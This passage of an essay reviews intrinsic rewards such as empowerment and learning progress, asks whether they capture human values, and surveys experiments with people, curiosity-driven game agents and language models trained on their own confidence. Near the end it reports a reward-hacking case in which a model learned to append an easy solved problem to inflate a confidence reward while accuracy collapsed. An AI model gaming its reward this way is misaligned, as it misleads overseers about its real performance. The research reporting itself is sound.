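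With empowerment, the image-based agent explored its starting room but still did not get through the exit. Adding empowerment to information gain helped it less than it helped the tabular agent. Mantiuk and colleagues then trained the image-based agent on intrinsic rewards alone in four simpler kinds of world, each either harmful or harmless and either predictable or random. Afterwards they tested it in new worlds of the same kind, where it earned reward only for reaching a goal.

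Rewards for novelty and information gain prepared the agent best for predictable worlds, while a reward for empowerment prepared it best for random ones. In predictable worlds, the agent that sought empowerment settled in what the researchers call a "comfort zone", away from walls and lava, where it had many paths available but took few of them. When walls or balls moved at random, it had to keep moving to stay in control, so it explored more. The agent that sought information gain explored widely in predictable worlds but got stuck watching the walls when they moved at random. The agent that sought novelty saw the least variety, because its internal description of a scene kept changing slightly and it could earn reward from those changes without going anywhere. Combining information gain and empowerment generally worked at least as well as either reward alone.

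An agent that maximised information gain exactly would stop seeking out random walls once it knew they were random. The image-based agent's information-gain reward was only an approximation. It measured how much each new image changed the agent's estimate of the current state, and a wall in an unexpected place changes that estimate no matter how much the agent has learned about walls. Its empowerment reward was also approximate, because it assumed that the agent picks actions at random instead of finding the best distribution of actions. These results therefore apply to computable approximations in very small worlds, and the exact formulas might lead to different behaviour.

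### A person with every option

A woman who is rich, healthy, free to live anywhere and able to take up almost any occupation might want none of it and spend her days on the sofa. Her empowerment would still be very high, because the maximum in the formula covers everything she could do, whether or not she wants to do it. It would stay the same if her interest in life came back. A machine built to raise her empowerment instead of its own would have little left to do for her, since her empowerment is already so high.

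Rewards for skill do reflect that something is missing. They would be low, because she sets herself no goals and gets better at nothing. But almost any goal would raise them. If she began to memorise telephone directories without caring about them, her competence progress could be as high as if she had taken up the cello and loved it.

Salge and colleagues could reply that they offer empowerment as a proxy for preparedness, and that they compare options only with everything else equal. The woman may want something next year and be glad she can still have it. This is a good reason for her to keep her options, but it depends on what she may come to want. It treats options as worth having for the sake of something else, as people usually treat money.

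Pursuing something one wants also tends to reduce one's options. Suppose the woman decides to bring up a child in a small town, which reduces the futures within her reach from sixteen to four. Her empowerment falls from 4 bits to 2. If she were maximising empowerment, she would refuse this commitment and most others for the same reason. The comfort zone in the grid worlds is a simple version of a life that avoids commitments.

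Low empowerment is easier to connect with what people care about. Salge and colleagues cite the psychologist Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, according to which people can suffer lasting harm when their actions have no effect or only random ones. They also cite experiments in which people linked low empowerment with frustration and performed better when it was high. This evidence supports keeping people out of sealed cells, but it gives much less support to adding a fourteenth outcome to thirteen, and none to doing so at the expense of other needs. *Self-determination theory and the facilitation of intrinsic motivation, social development, and well-being* names autonomy and relatedness as innate psychological needs beside competence. The woman on the sofa could have just as much empowerment even if she had nobody she was close to.

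## What people care about and what moves them to explore

A signal such as learning progress or empowerment could stand for what people care about if it described what moves them to act, and if what moves them to act were also what they care about. Psychologists have tested the first condition by recording what people do in games that let them choose their own activities. The second needs a separate argument, and everyday life has many counterexamples to it.

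### Five things that can come apart

A man plays a slot machine most evenings, though he has lost his savings, gets little pleasure from playing and wishes he could stop. His neighbour is sitting up for the third night with her feverish son. She is exhausted but would not want to be anywhere else. Nobody pays either of them or tells them to do these things.

An outcome reinforces someone's behaviour if it makes them more likely to repeat it. People want what draws them to act, and they enjoy what feels good at the time. Something is good for a person if it makes her life go better for her. She endorses something on reflection if she would still stand by it after thinking it over, knowing the facts. These five often coincide, as when someone is absorbed in a good book, but they don't for the gambler or the mother.

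| | The gambler | The mother |
|---|---|---|
| What reinforces the behaviour | An occasional payout | Her son settling when she holds his hand |
| What they want | To play again | Her son to get better |
| What they enjoy | A few seconds after a win | Almost nothing tonight |
| What is good for them | Stopping | More sleep, but also closeness to her son |
| What they endorse | Stopping | Staying |

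Money alone can't explain why the gambler keeps playing. If each spin costs £1 and one in twenty pays £18, he loses 10p a spin on average. A temporal-difference learner whose only reward was money would come to value a spin at about −10p and would stop playing. A win would still exceed that estimate by £17.10, but the other nineteen spins would each fall short by 90p, so the errors would cancel out.

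The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson offer an explanation that separates wanting from enjoying. *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998) describes rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the brain's reward areas. These rats would not eat and would have starved without help. But when the researchers put sugar on their tongues, the rats licked their lips as normal rats do, the usual sign that a rat likes a taste. In later experiments that raised dopamine instead, animals worked harder for sugar without seeming to enjoy it more. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine mainly makes animals want things. In their theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes this system over-sensitive, so an addict can crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less. The gambler fits this description, although most of the evidence for the theory comes from studies of drugs.

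People can likewise be curious about something without enjoying the knowledge once they have it. Desvaux and colleagues describe a recent model by Erdemli and others that separates wanting knowledge from liking it. In this model, people become curious about a gap in their knowledge if it seems relevant and manageable. If the gap matters a great deal but they feel unable to cope with the answer, they become anxious and avoid finding out. The mother might refuse to look up what her son's rash could mean, although no question matters more to her, and then spend an hour on quiz questions she will forget by morning. The strength of someone's curiosity is therefore a poor measure of how much the answer matters to them.

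Animals also want information that they cannot use. *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) reviews experiments in which monkeys waited for either a large or a small drink of juice. They could look at a pattern that showed which was coming or at one that didn't, and neither pattern changed the amount. The monkeys came to prefer the informative pattern, and in a later study they gave up a little juice to see it. New things can evidently also hold an animal's attention after it has learned to expect nothing good from them. In another experiment, an unfamiliar pattern meant that no reward was coming. The monkeys soon stopped licking in anticipation, but they kept looking at the pattern for dozens more trials.

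Enjoyment is also different from what people want for themselves and others. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain would think she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought that most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do certain things and not only to experience doing them. If the machine offered the mother the experience of watching her son's fever break, she would refuse it because he would still be ill.

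People may be reluctant partly because they are attached to the life they know. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked people to imagine that they were already living in such a machine, many chose to stay in it. This weakens Nozick's case as evidence of what people generally prefer, but the mother has a particular reason to refuse, because her son needs her outside the machine.

The thought experiment also applies to intrinsic rewards. An agent computes learning progress from its own sensations and predictions, so a simulated world with an endless supply of learnable puzzles would reward it as much as a real one. The same is true of empowerment if the designer measures it over what the agent senses, so neither reward would give the agent a reason to refuse to plug in.

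### Caring, and valuing something as an end

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew attention to desires about desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he describes an addict who wants the drug and also wants not to want it. When he takes the drug, he feels moved by a force other than his own will. The gambler is in the same position. In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), Frankfurt adds that caring about something is more than wanting it. A person who cares about something identifies with it, so she is worse off when it is harmed and better off when it thrives, and she is committed to going on caring.

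We can apply Frankfurt's idea by imagining that each of them is offered a pill that would remove the desire they are acting on. The gambler would take it gladly. The mother would be horrified by the offer, even though she could sleep all night if she stopped wanting to look after her son. The two desires may be equally strong, and the gambler and the mother may spend the same number of hours acting on them, so an observer who recorded only their behaviour would miss the difference.

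Endorsement at least distinguishes the gambler from the mother, but it has its own weaknesses as a guide to value. People can wholeheartedly endorse something cruel, and someone who has had few chances in life may endorse having few.

Christine Korsgaard (1983), in *Two Distinctions in Goodness*, separates two contrasts that philosophers had confused. The first concerns how people value a thing, either as an end ("final" value) or as a means. The second concerns where its goodness comes from, either the thing itself ("intrinsic" value) or something else. Korsgaard argues that something can have final value without intrinsic value. For example, the owner of a beautifully enamelled frying pan can prize it for its own sake, although it would be worth little in a world where nobody cooked or looked at it.

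A mother who sits up with her feverish son values being with him as an end, not only as a means to lowering his temperature. She would stay even if a nurse could lower it just as well. But the value of being there comes from him and their relationship, so sitting up beside an empty bed would not have that value. Curiosity may be similar. An amateur astronomer can value finding things out as an end, while the goodness of her doing so depends on what there is to find and on her caring about it.

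### From motive to value

Those who argue for treating curiosity as a value often point out that people explore, play and practise without pay or pressure. They infer that people do these things for their own sake, and therefore value them. On this view, a machine that maximised some measure of these activities would be pursuing something people value.

It is hard to establish that people do something for its own sake. Someone who does the crossword every morning may enjoy solving it, but she may also want to feel clever or to put off starting work. Oudeyer and colleagues report an objection that defining intrinsic motivation by the absence of a further purpose can be circular. If an observer calls an activity intrinsically motivated whenever he can't see its purpose, he can't then use intrinsic motivation to explain why people do it.

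The larger gap is between doing something for its own sake and valuing it. The gambler may no longer play for money but for the sake of playing, as people bite their nails or scroll through a news feed, and he would still deny that he values it. A defender could reply that the argument covers only activities people endorse on reflection. This reply works, but then the evidence for the value of curiosity is that people approve of being curious when they think about it. Their exploring without pay is at most a hint, since people endorse many of the things they freely keep doing, but far from all of them.

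Something people value may still be the wrong thing to maximise. The mother values nursing her son, but a machine that maximised nursing would need children to be sick. She cares about her son, and nursing is how she responds to his illness. Likewise, people who love solving puzzles usually want to solve them themselves. They would gain nothing from a machine that solved every puzzle first, even if the machine made enormous learning progress by doing so.

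### Values that grow out of reward

The best reply to these objections is that values must come from somewhere, and learning from reward is the most plausible source. Babies start with a few things that feel good or bad and learn to care about the rest, including justice and astronomy. If people learned from reward to care about everything they now value, it seems odd to insist that reward and value are separate.

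In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), Sotala develops a version of this idea. He considers hypothetical machines that would learn human values and act on them, and argues that the ordinary notion of a preference does not adequately define what they should learn. He proposes that human values are mental representations that encode the brain's value function. On this view, a person's idea of a friend or of a fair price carries a feeling that depends on the context and reflects what she has learned to expect from experience. Honesty could start as a way to avoid punishment and come to feel good in itself, much as the bays near the dispatch desk acquired value for the warehouse robot.

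Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield ask a related question in *Where does value come from?* (2019). Since animals receive no score from outside, Juechems and Summerfield suggest that they track their current state and their goal state on several dimensions at once, and that value comes from reducing the distance between the two. This resembles Hull's theory of drives, except that the goals need not be bodily. It also describes the mother better than curiosity does. Her goal is a healthy child, so a fall in his temperature from 39.5 to 38 degrees matters to her, and she can stop once he is well.

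These accounts make it plausible that reward helped to produce human values, but they still don't justify inferring what people value from what motivates them. The gambler has a learned value function too, and a slot machine's lights and sounds stir strong feelings in him. He may even have a target, such as winning back the £2,000 he has lost, and each payout brings him closer to it. A theory of how targets guide behaviour doesn't establish whether a target is worth having.

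Sotala's definition also counts against using an intrinsic reward as the value target. If a person's values are in her learned value function, they depend on both the rewards she started with and the life she led. Two people with the same inborn curiosity can come to care about different things. A designer who copied only the curiosity into a machine would leave out the other inborn rewards and all the experience. Someone who accepted Sotala's definition would have more reason to build a machine that studied what people have come to value.

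### Learning progress in adults and children

It is also uncertain whether the signals describe how people explore. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct test of learning progress, reported in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*. They recruited 400 people through a website for small online jobs, paid each $1 whatever their score, and analysed data from 382. On each turn, participants chose one of four families of cartoon monsters, met one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and learned whether they were right.

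The families differed in difficulty. In the easiest, the monsters varied in one feature, which determined what they ate. In the next, they varied in two features but only one mattered. In the third, the food depended on both features together. In the fourth, the computer picked the food at random each time, so there was nothing to learn. After 15 compulsory turns with each family, everyone chose freely among the families for 250 turns. The researchers told 196 people to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test. They gave the other 186 no goal.

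| Family | Share of turns, no goal given | Share of turns, told to learn |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 33.0% | 20.6% |
| Two features, one relevant | 21.4% | 19.3% |
| Two features together | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| Random | 23.4% | 36.9% |

Many people without a goal still set themselves a challenge. By the researchers' criterion, 120 of the 186 people without a goal mastered at least two families, and 52 mastered all three that could be learned. Of the 196 people told to learn, 146 mastered at least two and 88 mastered all three. (The paper reports 30% and 37% for mastering all three, but its own counts give 28% and 45%.) Those told to learn also finished with slightly higher scores, by just over a quarter of a standard deviation.

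But they spent over a third of their turns on the family that nobody could learn. This was partly reasonable, since they were told to learn about all four families, which implied that each could be learned. Still, we would expect much the same behavior from an agent that seeks prediction error.

To find out what guided the choices, Ten and colleagues gave each family a utility for each person at each turn:

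utility = w₁ × recent accuracy + w₂ × learning progress

Accuracy is the share of correct guesses among a person's last 15 about that family, and learning progress is the change in accuracy between the earlier and later parts of those 15 guesses. If someone's accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, progress is 0.3. The weights w₁ and w₂ differ from person to person, and people are more likely to choose families with a higher utility.

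The researchers compared models with the Akaike information criterion, which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter, so lower is better. A model in which people choose at random scores 2 × 250 × ln 4, or 693. The model with both accuracy and learning progress averaged 492 and fit best for 71% of those told to learn and 74% of the others. On average, it beat each person's next-best model by about 21 points, a large margin on this scale.

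This is good evidence that changes in accuracy affect what people choose, but much weaker evidence that people generally seek learning progress, because the model also fits well if someone avoids it. On a common scale, the average weight on learning progress was 0.079 for people with no goal and 0.062 for those told to learn, with standard deviations of about 0.64 in both groups. Averages that small are hard to distinguish from zero in groups of this size. The instructions had more effect on the weight on accuracy, which averaged 0.255 for people with no goal, who leaned towards families they were good at, and −0.232 for people told to learn, who leaned towards families they were bad at.

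Of the people whose choices depended mainly on learning progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose whatever they were worst at. The researchers formed these groups afterwards from the same choices that produced the learning, so the comparison can't prove that following progress caused the better results. It is consistent with the theory, though, because the group that followed progress spent less time on the random family.

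Other experiments have found similar effects. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people move freely between environments with noisy but learnable patterns. People were more likely to stay where they were making more progress, and both expected progress and visual novelty affected where they went next. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), Poli and colleagues report the same two influences in 102 Dutch four-year-olds, who guessed where cartoon characters were hiding. Children who were more interested in progress tended to learn better.

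Researchers still disagree about how to define learning progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that the usual formula may be a poor guide to exploration and that the size of a change in performance should count whether performance improves or worsens. If a monster family changed its diet halfway through the game, a player's accuracy would drop, so the formula of Ten and colleagues would give negative progress just when there was something new to learn. Chartouny and colleagues call for experiments that could distinguish between the different definitions.

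### Empowerment in a game of combinations

Brändle and her colleagues looked for empowerment in a game that people already played for fun. *Little Alchemy 2* gives the player earth, fire, water and air. Combining two elements sometimes makes a new one, which the player keeps. Earth and fire make lava, for example, and a long series of steps leads to life and then to a human. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs, about one in 75, make anything. The only reward is the new elements.

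In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (2023), Brändle, Stocks and colleagues analysed three weeks of play by 29,493 anonymous players, who tried about 4.7 million combinations of elements. They defined an element's empowerment as the number of other elements it can help to make, which is 83 for a human and only one for an alien. This count is much easier to calculate than the channel capacity that Salge and colleagues use.

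Players don't know these numbers in advance, so the researchers trained neural networks on parts of the game to estimate them from the meanings of the words. They then compared each combination a player chose with a random one the player could have tried, and measured how well each strategy predicted the choice. A coefficient of 0 would mean the strategy made no difference. The coefficient was 0.38 for empowerment and 0.22 for a preference for elements the player had seldom used.

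Much of empowerment's apparent effect reflects a simpler wish to make something that works, because a failed combination gives the player no empowerment. When Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures only with failures, empowerment still predicted choices, but its coefficient was only 0.08. This test used the game's true structure instead of the networks' estimates. In another check, which controlled for the estimated chance of success, the coefficient was 0.12. With millions of choices, chance can't explain either result, but both effects are small. A preference for elements the player had just used had a far larger coefficient, 1.76, partly because the game leaves those elements on the screen.

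People's decisions to keep playing are perhaps stronger evidence. Players were more likely to continue after making elements with high empowerment, and this effect (coefficient 0.41) was about as strong as empowerment's effect on their choices. Recent success itself made them slightly more likely to stop. The researchers suggest that players like to end on a success.

They also made two experimental versions with the same underlying structure. In one, 97 people played with ordinary names and pictures, and in the other, 98 played with scrambled pictures and meaningless names such as "Vode" and "Nank". The coefficient for empowerment was 0.30 with meaningful elements and −0.05 with meaningless ones, and people tried about three times as many combinations when the elements were meaningful.

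Brändle and colleagues conclude that people use their knowledge of the world to judge what will open up possibilities. But players may instead find some elements interesting in themselves. The game's designer thought of many things to do with life and humans, probably because people care about them, so those elements lead to many others. A player who wanted to make a human for its own sake would therefore look much like one seeking empowerment, and scrambling the pictures would remove that motive as well. The researchers mention a similar possibility, that players set themselves goals such as making a solar cell or chicken soup. Telling these motives apart would require elements that are dull but useful, or fascinating but useless.

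### Adults and children in an open world

A richer game gives people more to do but makes the measures harder to interpret. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 playing a version of Crafter for up to 20 minutes. The players saw a short video about the controller, but they had no score and weren't told what to achieve. They could find food, collect wood, build tools and fight monsters. The researchers measured how many of the game's milestones, such as making a pickaxe or mining coal, each player reached and how much of the map they saw.

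They also calculated entropy, information gain and empowerment from each player's actions. Entropy measures how evenly a player's time is spread over different situations. For information gain, they took log(1 + N), where N is the number of times a player had tried each action in each situation, so a first attempt adds 0.69 and a tenth adds about 0.10. For empowerment, they summed the one-step channel capacity over all the situations in the game, assuming that actions a player had never tried in a given situation had random results.

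Adults who reached more milestones scored higher on all three measures. Children who reached more milestones scored higher on entropy and empowerment but not on information gain, perhaps because the children tried many actions that had no effect. In both groups, entropy rose quickly and levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may matter more at the start of exploration and control more later.

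These correlations are weak evidence about motives, because the measures overlap with the milestones. The description of a situation includes what the player is carrying, so a player who makes a pickaxe enters new situations, which tends to raise entropy. She can then find out what her actions do in those situations, which raises her total empowerment. A player who wanted only to make a pickaxe would therefore score highly on both measures. Adults took about twice as many actions as children, which would also tend to raise the adults' totals.

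The result for information gain is also fragile. In the 2025 preprint of the same study, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan and colleagues reported no significant link between information gain and exploration in people of any age. In the published version, they report a significant link in adults, although the number of participants is the same. With two dozen people in each group, whether the link is significant can depend on details of the analysis.

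The strongest association in the study was between stating goals and making progress in the game. The researchers recorded what players said to themselves and had a language model pick out statements of goals, such as "I need meat!" Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who stated goals in a larger share of their remarks reached more milestones per life of their character, with a correlation of 0.80. The sample is small, and the researchers present the result as preliminary. But if it holds up, a full description of children's exploration will have to include what they were trying to do, which none of the three measures records.

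### Nine fruit flies

Researchers can also test intrinsic rewards on an animal whose brain they can record. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) used other scientists' recordings of nine fruit flies. Each fly walked on a floating ball in the dark, with its head held still, and turned left or right for no obvious reason. Activity in one small brain region predicted the direction of a turn 8 to 15 seconds ahead with 66.5% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for the fly's movements during those seconds and 50% for guessing.

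The researchers trained agents in a realistic simulated fly body on 20 intrinsic rewards, including prediction error, learning progress and four forms of empowerment. An agent chose among seven ready-made movements, such as walking forward, turning hard left and grooming. After training, they put the simulated flies on a simulated ball in the dark for nine 30-minute runs per reward. With nine of the 20 rewards, the agent never turned or turned only one way, which real flies don't do.

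Kutscher and colleagues judge Diversity Is All You Need to be the best overall match. This method rewards an agent for learning skills that are easy to tell apart and for varying its movements within each skill. The agent used a different skill in each run, and the skills ranged from strongly left-turning to strongly right-turning, much as the flies did. Untrained agents that were also given a different skill in each run varied far less.

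How well the agent matches the flies depends on the measure. The agent's internal activity predicted its turns with 82.1% accuracy and its movements predicted them with 74.7%, both well above the flies' figures. The researchers emphasise the ratio between the two accuracies, which is about 1.1 in both the agent and the flies. A curiosity method called Never Give Up came much closer to the flies' accuracies, with 65.4% from internal activity and 66.3% from movements. The researchers also examined seven sets of internal activity in each agent and used the one that predicted turns best, whereas for the flies they used a single brain region.

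Even a perfect match would not show that a fly is trying to be different. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly follows one fairly fixed strategy, and that evolution favoured variation across the population because different strategies together cover more ground. If so, the reward describes something useful about the population that no single fly pursues. Similarly, a formula can reproduce a pattern in a person's behaviour without being the reason she acts, let alone a reason she would endorse.

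### Care for other people

None of these experiments measured how much anyone cared for another person. Nobody's welfare depended on the monsters' diets, and people played the alchemy game alone. The children in Crafter could fight monsters but had no companion to rescue or share food with. Economists measure fairness by, for example, letting one person divide a sum of money with a stranger, but nobody in these studies faced such a choice. We therefore could not learn from a better fit to the data whether curiosity or empowerment captures anything of fairness or love.

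The gambler and the mother suggest that it would not. The gambler's spins are random and he can't change the odds, so his learning progress is about zero and he has almost no empowerment over the result. By the third night, the mother has learned all she is going to learn about fevers, and for hours at a time there may be nothing she can do to bring the child's fever down, so her learning progress and her empowerment over what she cares about are also close to zero. A machine that maximised either signal would have the same reason to leave the child as to leave the slot machine.

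## What agents learn when trained on intrinsic rewards

An agent trained on an intrinsic reward might still learn to do useful things, even if no such reward captures what people value. Researchers test this by training an agent with little or no task reward and then measuring how well it does at a task. The older experiments rewarded curiosity in video games. Since 2025, researchers have run similar experiments on language models, but most of these reward confidence rather than curiosity.

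### Curiosity alone in 54 environments

For *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents with prediction error as the only reward in 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a two-player version of *Pong*, two mazes and two physics simulations. They recorded the game scores but never gave them to the agents as rewards.

They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it reveals a lot about the task. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, an agent that earns 1 for every step it stays alive will reach a high score. Without the signal, losing the last life takes the agent back to the opening screen. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because they had seen that screen many times and could predict what followed.

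The agents predicted features of the next screen, and the researchers compared several kinds of feature. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. The curious agent scored higher than a randomly acting one in 75% of the Atari games when it used features learned by inferring its own actions, and in 70% when it used features from a network with fixed random weights.

Random play is a low standard, but in some games the curious agents scored comparably to agents trained on the score. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the agent got through 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. It explored much more of the game when the researchers trained it on 2,048 copies at once instead of 128. In other games, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, a curious agent did worse than a random one.

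Burda and colleagues attribute the good scores to game design. To keep players interested, designers put new scenery and enemies where only a skilful player will reach them, and send careless players back to the start. In *Breakout*, each brick the ball removes leaves a more complicated pattern, so an agent that seeks surprise has a reason to keep hitting bricks. Because the designers had already tied novelty to success, these results are little evidence of what agents would do in environments where nobody has done so. In the warehouse, for example, a robot sees more new things by toppling shelves than by delivering parcels.

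In the two-player *Pong* experiment, a single curious agent controlled both paddles and learned to keep the ball in play for longer and longer. The rallies eventually became so long that the game software broke down and began cycling through random background colours. Burda and colleagues count this as learning to play without a teacher. The agent did learn to return the ball, but a person playing *Pong* usually wants the opponent to miss.

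The researchers saw no agent get stuck on noise in the games, so they built a test for this. They used a maze of nine rooms, with a reward only for reaching the last one. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal, while agents that also had a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Agents then learned far more slowly, although some still learned to reach the goal after long training.

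### Measuring behaviour without training on the measure

Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, tried a way of comparing intrinsic rewards that takes less computation. They stored the behaviour of a varied set of agents, then calculated how much of each reward every agent would have earned.

They used three Atari games (*Breakout*, the submarine game *Seaquest* and *Montezuma's Revenge*) and a wood-collecting task in the block-building game *Minecraft*. In each Atari game they recorded seven agents. One did nothing, one acted at random and one learned from the score. The other four used one of two curiosity methods (prediction error in learned features or random network distillation), either with or without the score. They recorded five of these agents in *Minecraft*. In total, the recordings covered 26 combinations of agent and game and more than two billion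 time steps.

To make the calculations manageable, the researchers shrank every image to 8 × 8 pixels with four levels of brightness. Input entropy measured how evenly an agent's time was spread over the resulting images. Information gain measured how much an agent could have learned about which image follows which action. Empowerment measured how much information the agent's actual actions carried about the next image. It therefore depended on what the agent did, unlike the channel capacity that Salge and colleagues use. The researchers also compared each agent with recordings of people playing the same game, dividing the number of different images both had seen by the number either had seen.

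| Measure | Correlation with similarity to people | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Matusch and colleagues conclude that intrinsic rewards may be a better guide than game scores for anyone who wants an agent to behave like a human player. But they measured similarity by the overlap between the images agents saw and the images people saw, which is a loose measure of similar behavior. An agent that sees many different images has more chances to see the ones people saw, whatever it is trying to do, so we should expect some link between this overlap and input entropy. The overlap was also small, at most 3.5% in *Breakout* and 1.2% in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the researchers did not know what instructions the human players had received.

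Including the agent that did nothing also strengthens the correlations, because it came last on nearly everything. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the correlation between input entropy and task reward is 0.19 across all seven agents, but −0.12 when recalculated from the published values without the idle agent. In the same game, the agent with the highest empowerment was a curiosity-driven one trained without the score, and it earned no points.

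Some of the individual results suggest that an agent trained to maximise one of these measures could score well by making constant, aimless movements. In *Minecraft*, the random agent had the highest input entropy and information gain, probably because swinging the camera around produces many different images. In *Breakout*, the random agent had the highest empowerment, because almost every action moves the paddle. A correlation across stored behaviour would not reveal this problem.

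### Rewarding a language model for confidence

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks one. To improve a model's mathematics by reinforcement learning, researchers usually have it write several solutions to each problem and reward those whose final answer matches an answer key. This method doesn't work for the many problems that have no answer key.

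Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replaced the key with the model's own confidence. They call their method Intuitor, and its reward, self-certainty, measures how far the model's probabilities are from treating all tokens as equally likely:

self-certainty = average over the tokens written of KL(U ‖ p)

KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/V) × Σ log(V × pⱼ)

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, pⱼ is the probability of token j, and U gives every token the probability 1/V. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the self-certainty of a step is 0 if the model gives each token 0.25, 0.62 bits if it gives one token 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, and 2.99 bits if it gives one token 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. These values are the same whether or not the favoured token is sensible.

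The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares solutions to the same problem. Zhao and colleagues had the model write seven solutions, u₁ to u₇ being their self-certainties, and gave each solution a score called its advantage:

advantage = (uᵢ − mean of the seven) / standard deviation of the seven

If the seven solutions have an average self-certainty of 16 with a standard deviation of 2, a solution with a self-certainty of 19 has an advantage of 1.5. The method makes the tokens of that solution more likely and the tokens of solutions below the average less likely. A small penalty limits how far the model drifts from its original state.

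The main experiments trained two small Qwen models on 7,500 competition problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the larger model, which has three billion parameters. GSM8K consists of school word problems and MATH500 of competition problems. LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval-O test programming, which was not part of the training.

| Reward during training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
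|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Matching the answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Matching the most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding a model for its confidence, without any information about the right answers, produced most of the improvement in mathematics that using an answer key did, and a larger improvement in programming. Zhao and colleagues think this reward helps because models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, and because a model can raise its confidence by reasoning in more detail before it answers.

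The model trained with the confidence reward also improved quickly, scoring 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500 after ten training steps, well ahead of the model trained with the answer key. But by the end of training, both of its scores had fallen slightly, while the other model's had kept rising.

### Better formatting, then fewer right answers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, studied what happens later in training. They used the same training problems and some of the same settings to test three rewards: self-certainty and two based on entropy. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that all three make the model's choice of tokens less varied. In most of their experiments, performance rose for about the first 20 steps and then fell. Some runs collapsed, with responses suddenly becoming very short.

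To find out what had improved, they sorted the three-billion-parameter model's MATH500 responses by whether the answer was right and whether it was in the required format.

| Training steps | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The paper gives the last total as 235, but that is the number of wrong answers in its own breakdown. An automatic grader counts only answers in the right format, and by that count the model improved from 260 to 288. Yet the number of right answers in any format did not rise. The untrained model had often written at length without putting its answer where the grader checks, and training on confidence made its responses more direct. By step 40, it was formatting nearly everything correctly but giving 30 fewer right answers than at the start.

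Zhang and colleagues describe this as a move from too little confidence to too much. By step 40, words such as "but", "wait" and "because" appeared less than half as often in the model's responses. These words often open a new line of reasoning, so a model tends to be uncertain when it produces them, and a reward for certainty discourages them. This helps at first if the model rechecks its reasoning too much, but with further training the model settles on its first idea even when that idea is wrong. A Qwen model already trained on a large amount of mathematics kept improving, perhaps because its first ideas were more often right.

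Models already tuned to follow instructions gained little from training on self-certainty. To investigate, the researchers averaged the weights of an untuned model and its tuned counterpart in different proportions. Training still helped substantially when the tuned model made up 15% or less of the mixture, but it helped little or not at all from 20% upwards. They attribute this to the tuned model's greater confidence at the start of training. But tuned models also make fewer formatting mistakes, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

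Zhao and colleagues are more optimistic about long training. In one of their tests, the reward was based on how confident a frozen copy of the original model was in the answers. After about 100 updates, the model under training had learned to append an easy, already solved problem to its answer. The frozen copy was very confident about this addition, so the reward rose while accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the model under training measured its own confidence, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that such a reward resists exploitation. But Zhang and colleagues also took their rewards from the model under training, and performance still fell. Letting the measure change with the model seems to prevent one kind of exploitation without ensuring that confidence matches correctness.

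### Rewarding agreement

A model can also be rewarded for giving consistent answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model write 32 solutions to each problem. A solution received a reward of 1 if its final answer was the most common of the 32, and 0 otherwise. If 20 solutions give the answer 12 and the rest give 15, the 20 receive the reward even if the right answer is 15.

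The researchers trained the model on three separate collections of problems and tested it on competition exams it had not seen. Its peak accuracy was roughly double its original accuracy, whichever collection it trained on. With two of the collections, it matched a model trained on the right answers. With the largest, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, it matched that model at first, but its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed.

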